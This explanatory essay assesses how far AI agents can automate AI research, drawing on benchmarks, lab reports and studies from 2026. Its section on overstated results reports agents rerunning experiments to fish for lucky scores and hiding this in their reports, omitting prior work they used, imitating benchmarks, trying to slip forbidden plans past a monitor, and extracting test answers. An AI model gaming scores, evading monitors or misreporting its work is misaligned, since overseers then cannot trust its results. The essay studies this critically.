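The best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96%, for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For all ten failures, models trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

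For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average.

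The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. The comparison shows that many quick trials with feedback can beat one careful guess, but it is weak evidence about who has the better ideas. In another experiment, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The starting idea may not matter much when an agent can improve its score this quickly.

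The agents mostly refined what they found in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique published in 2023. Their fixes also seem to have made the model worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in half of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities is therefore too strong.

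The agents' progress depended heavily on having a measurable target. They could find out within an hour or so whether an idea had helped, so having many bad ideas did little harm. Premise 2 holds in this situation, because a fairly reliable check turns extra attempts into progress. But people had decided which ten failures mattered, chosen the benchmarks and inspected examples from each by hand. This work was not trivial, since the agents' methods did not generalise when they had only one benchmark to improve. Chen and colleagues also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

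### One paper to match

Some research tests require a new idea as well as a high score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a method for further training a pretrained model, and the method has to beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compares the improvement with that from self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which human researchers introduced in a recent paper. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

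In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper in training and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, roughly 40 times the 75 or so hours that Chen and colleagues' agents spent training 150 methods for half an hour each. However, each experiment in InnovationEval may have needed far more GPU time.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs that had nothing to do with the method. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out the effect of the repeats, 15% of the gain remained. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

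Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. While Epoch AI was preparing the results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments and submitted something else. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these three models matched the original result.

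That seems to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents can do all the engineering. This may be because the two tests involve different kinds of difficulty. A crashed machine produces an error message, and the agent can keep trying until the message goes away. If a training method runs but works badly, no message shows whether the idea is wrong, a setting is off by a factor of ten, or a bug is making learning a little worse. Human researchers also find these problems hard to diagnose.

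InnovationEval has used only one target paper so far, so we can't tell whether SDPO was unusually hard to match. SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success, while most attempts by human researchers to beat a strong method presumably fail and never become papers. An agent that falls short of SDPO could still be as good as an average researcher with the same budget. The test does show that these agents can't reliably produce results at SDPO's level. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

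### A research group's own work

Epoch AI also tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric that lists what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

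In November, Hong (2026) graded the output of six models by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

An employer needs work that meets all the requirements, so a score of 82% can be further from usable work than it sounds. Shortfalls compound much as errors do over a long task. If a project had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 82% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. Hong and colleagues say their staff would have rejected or revised every one of the October outputs if a person had submitted it.

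On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They were better at proposing research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could run. They also had trouble picking out the key findings. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

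Progress on these tasks can be quick. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If the October and November scores are comparable, Fable gained 17 points in one month. The gain came with a new model, so it supports the broad reading.

### Reports that overstate the results

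In InnovationEval, readers could not rely on the agents' reports of their results. Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, had trouble making progress and repeated nearly identical training runs, keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's report did not mention Sol's reruns.

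If a method has no effect and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. When researchers are looking for a small gain, that can be enough to make a useless method look like a discovery.

Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work behind them, even where the model's reasoning showed it had used that work. GPT-6 Astra did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the provided code for that name. Few of these statements were false, but they left out what a reader would most need to know. Owen and Bye therefore conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which takes away much of the benefit of automating it.

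The automated alignment researchers also cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues had a model search the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

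The agents usually revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, which made this kind of monitoring possible. Anthropic warns that future models may not. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they recovered 97% of the performance gap, far more than human researchers had. They also found ways to cheat the scoring. Anthropic has since described Claude extracting test answers from a remote server and cherry-picking results.

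Kirgis and colleagues saw nothing like this. Their agents began with more appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This may be partly because the agents had no score to maximize. Repeating a run helps when a leaderboard records the best score, but it does little for a paper that a reviewer will read as a whole. If so, the clear target that helps an agent make progress also gives it something to game. But two runs are too few to establish this, and papers without an obvious score can have many other problems. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a December 2026 study of 135 papers written by nine agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 papers, and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

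### Whether a better scaffold would have changed the outcome

The table puts the tests in order, starting with the one that had the clearest measure of success.

| Test | How the goal was measured | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researchers | Benchmark scores after every short trial | 26% to 96% of the gap closed |
| InnovationEval | A training score, compared with one paper's gain | 15% of the gain |
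| Epoch AI's own work | Staff grades against a list of requirements | 82% of the requirements met |
| The AI Scientist | Opinions of workshop reviewers | One paper of three above the threshold |
| Shadow evaluations | Opinions of people who had studied the same question | 2 out of 6 |

Agents did best where the measure was clearest, except on InnovationEval, where they failed despite a good measure. The alignment researchers could succeed by adapting published methods to small models with a lot of room for improvement, while InnovationEval required something new that would beat an already strong method. The tests therefore differ in difficulty as well as in measurement, and five tests are too few to separate the two effects.

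The scaffold helped the alignment researchers. The share of the sycophancy gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison used single runs, so the figures are only suggestive. Because the task has a score, developers could keep improving the scaffold by trial and error, as systems like ADAS do, and further gains seem likely.

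In InnovationEval, a scaffold could have repeated every promising run with new random seeds and reported the average. That would have stopped the agents from misleading anyone with lucky scores and saved chip time for real experiments, but it would not have supplied a better method. A scaffold might have done more for Fable 5.1, which gave up on SDPO after a few bad results. Requiring it to search systematically for bugs before dropping a method could have helped it carry out an idea it already knew.

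Some of the faults in Epoch AI's tests look just as easy to fix. A check that every run had returned an answer would have caught Astra's mistake with the token budget. Having the model criticise and revise its own drafts is less promising, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A scaffold that let such a model choose between two versions might well keep the worse one.

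A program can also check for the AI Scientist's wrong citations and duplicated figures, but not for naive ideas. The system can generate many more ideas, but it then needs to recognise the good ones, and its reviewer accepts half of the papers that a conference would reject.

Only the shadow evaluations tested a different scaffold directly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so a defect in OpenClaw probably doesn't explain them. A scaffold designed for research might still do better than OpenClaw or Codex, and it could certainly enforce the nine-page limit, which both of the original agents' papers exceeded.

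Getting an agent to explore properly is harder. Kirgis and colleagues had already told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed themselves too early. A stricter rule could make an agent spend the time exploring, but the agent would still have to choose what to explore. The scaffold could also force a fresh start after several bad reviews. That would help only if the AI reviewer could recognise a good paper, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it could, because both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could also use such a reviewer's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train models to do the kind of research that these agents could not.

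## Judgement, learning on the job and new ideas

The agents in these tests could run experiments, but they often chose poor ones or misread the results. Sceptics think such failures happen because the agents lack abilities that a scaffold can't supply: research taste, learning on the job and having new ideas. If a model must have these abilities in its weights before a scaffold can use them, the narrow reading fails however good scaffolds become. The broad reading can still hold if training produces these abilities.

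### Long tasks and judgement

METR's time horizons are growing faster than when METR introduced the measure. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% horizon of models such as o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate, and a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in about 20 months.

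The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates both, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. There is also little data on long tasks. In the January version of METR's test (METR, 2026), 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. The November update adds longer tasks, but their human times are estimates.

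Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't equally hard at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it gives no reason to doubt the recent doublings.

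The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of AI research and requires deciding what is worth measuring. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

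Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it. Both statements can be true if METR's bar is lower than what its staff would use. Judgement on this task seems to have improved within a year, though from a low level and much less measurably than coding.

Companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By the first ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours could reliably do only about an hour of OpenAI's real work. The extrapolations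 are other people's, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's own tests. But they do show that it is risky to assume a model with a one-week horizon on the chart could do a week of laboratory work.

One likely cause is that developers reward models during training for results that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

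### Can experiments replace taste?

The argument that taste is a barrier to the narrow reading runs as follows:

- Good research depends on choosing questions, designing experiments that could settle them, and working out what the results mean.
- Researchers can't fully explain how they do this. Their papers describe the experiments that worked and seldom say why they passed over the alternatives.
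- A scaffold can give a model only what people have written down and what the model itself has produced.
- The model must therefore already have the skill.

This leaves out the results of experiments, which a scaffold can also give the model. Trying an idea can replace judging in advance whether it is good. Suppose one in five of a skilled researcher's ideas works, and one in 50 of an agent's. The agent then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. If an experiment takes half an hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour, each success costs the agent $50 and the researcher $5, and hardly anyone would pay for better judgement to save the difference. If an experiment is a training run that costs $1 million, each success costs the agent $50 million and the researcher $5 million.

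Poor taste also makes positive results less trustworthy. If a test passes every good idea but also 5% of bad ones, 83% of the researcher's passing ideas are good, compared with only 29% of the agent's. A second, independent test of the ideas that passed would raise the agent's share to 89%, and only about seven in every hundred ideas would need it. But a retest can't correct a flaw that both tests share, such as a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing, and noticing such a flaw takes judgement.

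The automated alignment researchers worked in favourable conditions, with half-hour trials and several benchmarks that people had chosen. Their success is good evidence that making many attempts can replace some of the taste needed to choose methods, but since experiments can't score goals, it doesn't show that the same is true of choosing goals.

As for the broad reading, a skill can be hard to explain and still be possible to train. People can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and models learned grammar from examples without anyone stating the rules. To train taste, developers need many research decisions and some verdict on each. AI companies already have part of this in their records of many experiments, but the records don't show how the experiments that nobody ran would have turned out. The progress on designing evaluations suggests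 that judgement can improve from one generation of models to the next, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* gives one researcher's impression of how models have improved. The researcher repeatedly asks models to reproduce one of their old workshop papers, in which a program evolves 3D shapes until an image model matches them to a word such as "elephant". Models once needed paragraphs of instructions and now need little more than a link to the paper. They still make mistakes when debugging the code and when judging the shapes by eye, which the researcher expects to change within a year. The models have not yet come up with a simple, neat idea like the paper's own, but the researcher thinks this may not matter much for automated research. That view is reasonable only if most progress comes from testing many ordinary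 ideas rather than from a few unusual ones.

### What agents do with evidence

Taste includes knowing what to do with a result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight areas of science. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b in both a ReAct loop and a scaffold that used the models' built-in format for calling tools. Because every model ran in both scaffolds, the researchers could estimate the effects of model and scaffold separately.

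Some of the tasks mostly involve carrying out a procedure, such as simulating how a material melts, while others require the agent to form hypotheses. In one, the agent gets a small simulated sample of a solution and has to find out which metals it contains by adding chemicals, heating it and observing the changes. If adding a chloride produces a white solid, for example, the metal could be silver or one form of mercury. A careful chemist would then add ammonia, which dissolves the silver compound and blackens the mercury one. The best agents came close to full marks on procedures with plenty of guidance, but none reached 60% on the chemistry task when there were 15 or more possible metals.

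To find out why, the researchers gave the models short questions about the knowledge and the reasoning that each area requires. They estimated a model's ability θ from

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the difficulty of a question and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, together with the task and the scaffold, to predict success in the full runs. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the area and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

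The 1.5% figure is weaker evidence against scaffolds than it looks, because it comes from comparing two similar scaffolds and three very different models. Both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its commands, and neither had a planner, a reviewer or a rule about testing hypotheses. The models' release dates ranged from 2024 to late 2025. A comparison like this will nearly always show that the model matters more than the scaffold.

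The findings about the agents' habits are more useful. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the ReAct runs, for instance as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and then counted certain patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never changes a belief | 71% |
| It gathers a result and carries on without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and doesn't test it | 53% |
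| It changes a belief because a result refutes it | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

On 25 runs that people also labelled, Claude's labels agreed with theirs 95.7% of the time. But the labels cover only what an agent wrote, and an agent can act on a result without mentioning it. Ignoring a result is also often harmless in a routine procedure, where the result may only confirm that a download worked. In Ríos-García and colleagues' data, agents ignored results in 82% of the procedural runs and 60% of the hypothesis-driven ones. This doesn't fit their conclusion that agents reason in the same way whatever the task requires, because the agents used evidence more where it mattered more. They still used it far too little, and 63% of the hypothesis-driven runs contained a hypothesis that the agent never tested.

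The researchers also tried what they call an extreme form of scaffolding, in which an agent starts with part of the record of an earlier successful run. On procedures, one or two good opening steps made the agents succeed more often. On the chemistry task, and on two others that involve identifying a molecule or planning how to make one, the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

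Ríos-García and colleagues infer that scaffolds alone can't repair these habits and that developers must train models to reason scientifically. Their experiment supports this for hints and examples, but it didn't test a scaffold that blocks a final answer until the agent has tried to refute it. Such a rule would directly address the untested hypotheses and could make an agent run a test. The agent would still have to choose a test that could prove it wrong, and then accept the result. The shadow evaluations give little reason to expect agents to accept it, because they mostly responded to sound criticism by adding caveats.

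### Learning on the job

A person who joins a research group is of limited use at first and much more useful a year later. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that models lack this kind of growth. The argument in Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, has three premises:

- People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice.
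- A model's weights don't change as it works, so it loses what it picked up in a session unless something records it.
- Written notes can't hold much of what people learn through practice.

A model can therefore be better than a new employee and still be unable to replace an experienced one. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and improves the written instructions for the next student. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play Charlie Parker's music.

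Patel's evidence comes from his own experience. After spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, he rated models five out of ten at simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten about four paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Models can therefore learn from feedback within a session, though they have difficulty keeping what they learn.

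Scaffolds use notes to preserve what a model learns on the job. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement he and it had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change. He expects summaries to work better for software than for other work, since so much of software is text. AI research is similar in this respect, because its code, logs and results are already text. But good researchers also learn which results to distrust, and may find that hard to write down.

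The evidence from 2026 suggests that notes help if the model can use them. The automated alignment researchers seemed to benefit from their shared forum, but some of the Qwen agents in the tuning study by Ferreira and colleagues kept running out of memory even though they had a full record of earlier experiments.

A longer context window would reduce the need for summaries. If people think at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes, an eight-hour day comes to 48,000 tokens, and a window of a million tokens would hold about a month of work. The six months of experience in Patel's example of a video editor would take about six million. However, a model may not use all that text well, and Zhao's tests on small models suggest that extra text can even make a model less accurate.

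Developers can also retrain the model on what happened at work, but this counts only towards the broad reading. Patel objects that people don't learn this way. His editors improved by noticing small things, and nobody had to build a training environment for each part of their job. Current methods also need far more examples than people do. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training, while an editor might get a few hundred comments in six months.

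Copying a model makes up for some of this inefficiency. An employee's experience mostly stays with that employee, but a company that retrains its model can give every copy what thousands of copies have learned. An AI laboratory could also afford a lot of inefficient training for the single job of AI research. Patel agrees that copies could pool their experience, and thinks that AI systems might improve very quickly once they can learn as they work.

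In a later update, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that companies pay to train models in specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. This argument leaves out two possibilities. The companies may want models with these skills to sell now, or they might use this kind of training to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work on learning on the job. Patel's argument better supports the claim that AI won't soon replace most office workers than the claim that it can't do AI research.

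METR's time horizons don't show how well models learn on the job, because they compare models with capable people who are new to each task. A model could match a newcomer on a week-long task and still do worse than someone with a year's experience. To measure that difference, researchers would have to give an agent and a new employee the same series of related projects and compare how much each improves between the first and the last. Until 2025 there was little point in running such a test, because models couldn't finish projects long enough to learn much from. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work as easily as a person does.

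### Open problems in mathematics

Another argument is that models can't make real advances because they are trained to predict text that people have written. On this view, a model can only recombine what people already know, and real advances need something more.

The argument depends on what "recombine" means. Every proof, including those by human mathematicians, combines known axioms and rules of inference, so being limited to recombination in that sense wouldn't rule out any proof. The argument is more substantial if it means that a model can't solve a problem that has defeated experts with the same knowledge, but the mathematical results of 2026 refute that version.

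On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean the next day. As OpenAI explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around in. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

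The following month brought a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost alike. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

$$\det = ad-bc,\qquad \operatorname{perm}=ad+bc$$

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 50 × 50 table with roughly 40,000 multiplications, while the best known general methods for the permanent take more than 10¹⁵ operations. VP ≠ VNP means that no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps limited to some fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking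 wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the models or the companies about whether the proofs are valid. It is much harder to tell what produced them. The Claude models behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were unreleased, so outsiders couldn't run them in a different scaffold to see what the scaffold added. The cost estimate by Leech and colleagues covers only an earlier batch of OpenAI's proofs, and the famous problems may have cost far more. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed before it. These results are therefore strong evidence for the broad reading in mathematics, but little evidence for or against the narrow one. However, two companies' systems both proved VP ≠ VNP, which suggests that success didn't depend on one particular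 scaffold.

The proofs also don't show whether the models have the taste to find a question worth answering, because people had posed these problems decades earlier and agreed that they were important. And a system working on a proof can check intermediate results before building on them, which the agents in InnovationEval couldn't do when they tried to invent a training method.

### General relativity from what was known in 1911

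Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a harder test of originality, which *The Free Press Journal* described in "'It's Soon'" (2026). Developers would train a model only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Most of the ingredients existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity and had the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside a small closed box. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that passed the test would be recombining these ingredients, as Einstein did with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Einstein's achievement was to pick them out from everything else in print and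 to give up the assumption that space is flat.

Suppose a scaffold had the 1911 model propose thousands of theories and kept those that fitted the observations. Mercury's orbit would be the obvious check, but wrong theories can pass it too. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the orbit. Others proposed unseen matter near the Sun. A program that scored theories only on Mercury would accept Hall's formula along with Einstein's, and choosing between them would take either judgement or new observations. Today's examiners could use the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919, which the model would not have seen, but researchers working on a new problem have no examiners who already know the answer.

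The prompt also matters, because a request for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would give away which problem to work on. That choice wasn't obvious at the time. Max Planck, a leading physicist, reportedly advised Einstein against working on gravity. A model that chose the problem itself would show taste as well as originality.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a model trained on so little might reason badly in general. Success would be more informative, provided the training data contained no later text. Even one footnote in a modern edition of an old physics book could reveal the answer.

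## Faster research inside AI companies, and the limits set by compute

A model can be useful in research without being exceptionally original. Researchers at the leading AI companies now give work to agents every day, and since the summer of 2026 the companies and METR have published figures on how this affects the pace of research. Nearly all of them measure how much AI speeds up human researchers, not whether it could replace them.

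### Why a speed-up is only indirect evidence

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic about partly automated jobs also works in reverse. If a laboratory works *S* times as fast because AI does a fraction *f* of the job instantly, then

$$f=1-\frac{1}{S}$$

A laboratory that works twice as fast has automated the equivalent of half the job. Full automation requires the automated fraction, *f*, to equal 1, and no measured speed-up can establish that. If models never learned to choose projects well, and choosing took a tenth of researchers' time, a laboratory could become at most ten times as fast.

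Conversely, a company could replace every researcher and still see little speed-up if chips were the limit.

People also mean different things by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates several meanings:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** AI helps as much as if all employees worked *X* times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
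- **Parallel labour acceleration:** AI helps as much as if the company had *X* times as many employees with similar skills.
- **Current work acceleration:** last week's work would have taken *X* times as long without AI.

A researcher who can get a chart from AI in a minute may ask for ten, but would have made only two by hand. The same week's work would have taken far longer without AI, but the eight extra charts may have been worth very little. More staff are also less useful than faster staff, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

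In spring 2026 Anthropic surveyed its staff about its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported a fourfold productivity gain. Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell which meaning of "productivity gain" it intended. He guessed, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration was about 1.55 times.

Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about the code is doubtful because agents may write more lines to do the same thing.

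Assigning the tools at random avoids most of this guesswork. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that better models make people faster at a task with a clear score, but it doesn't show what either model would have done without the people.

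### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure doesn't measure output. An agent that spends six hours on a job a person could do in two adds three-quarters of an agent-workday but saves only a quarter of a human one. The trend is easier to interpret than the level. Until June, agents' total running time was still below total human working time.

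Spending also rose quickly. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $120 an hour, Ord's rate for a human engineer, $600 would buy five hours of an engineer's work.

Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but they still needed people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge tasks from January to July, counting only those whose outcome the classifier could determine. A human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't distinguish between a researcher who answered a quick question and one who prevented the task from failing, but either way someone had to be available. This fits OpenAI's description of its system as a research intern, which works under human direction.

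OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Counting tokens probably understates planning, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer tokens than writing the code for one. OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities is better evidence that agents do little planning.

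Agents also save researchers' time, and sometimes chip time, by finding the faults in broken experiments, though this gain is less visible. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems.

In November OpenAI published an update called *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. A project that involves both kinds of work still needs a person for the coding. The heaviest users were by then spending up to $23,000 a day on agents.

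### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's figures measure the inputs to research more than its results. METR tried to measure results at Anthropic by checking whether the company's models were improving faster than before. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for this work but no payment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

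The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of ability. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

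Internal models make a large difference to this conclusion. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the recent internal models no longer fit that account. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

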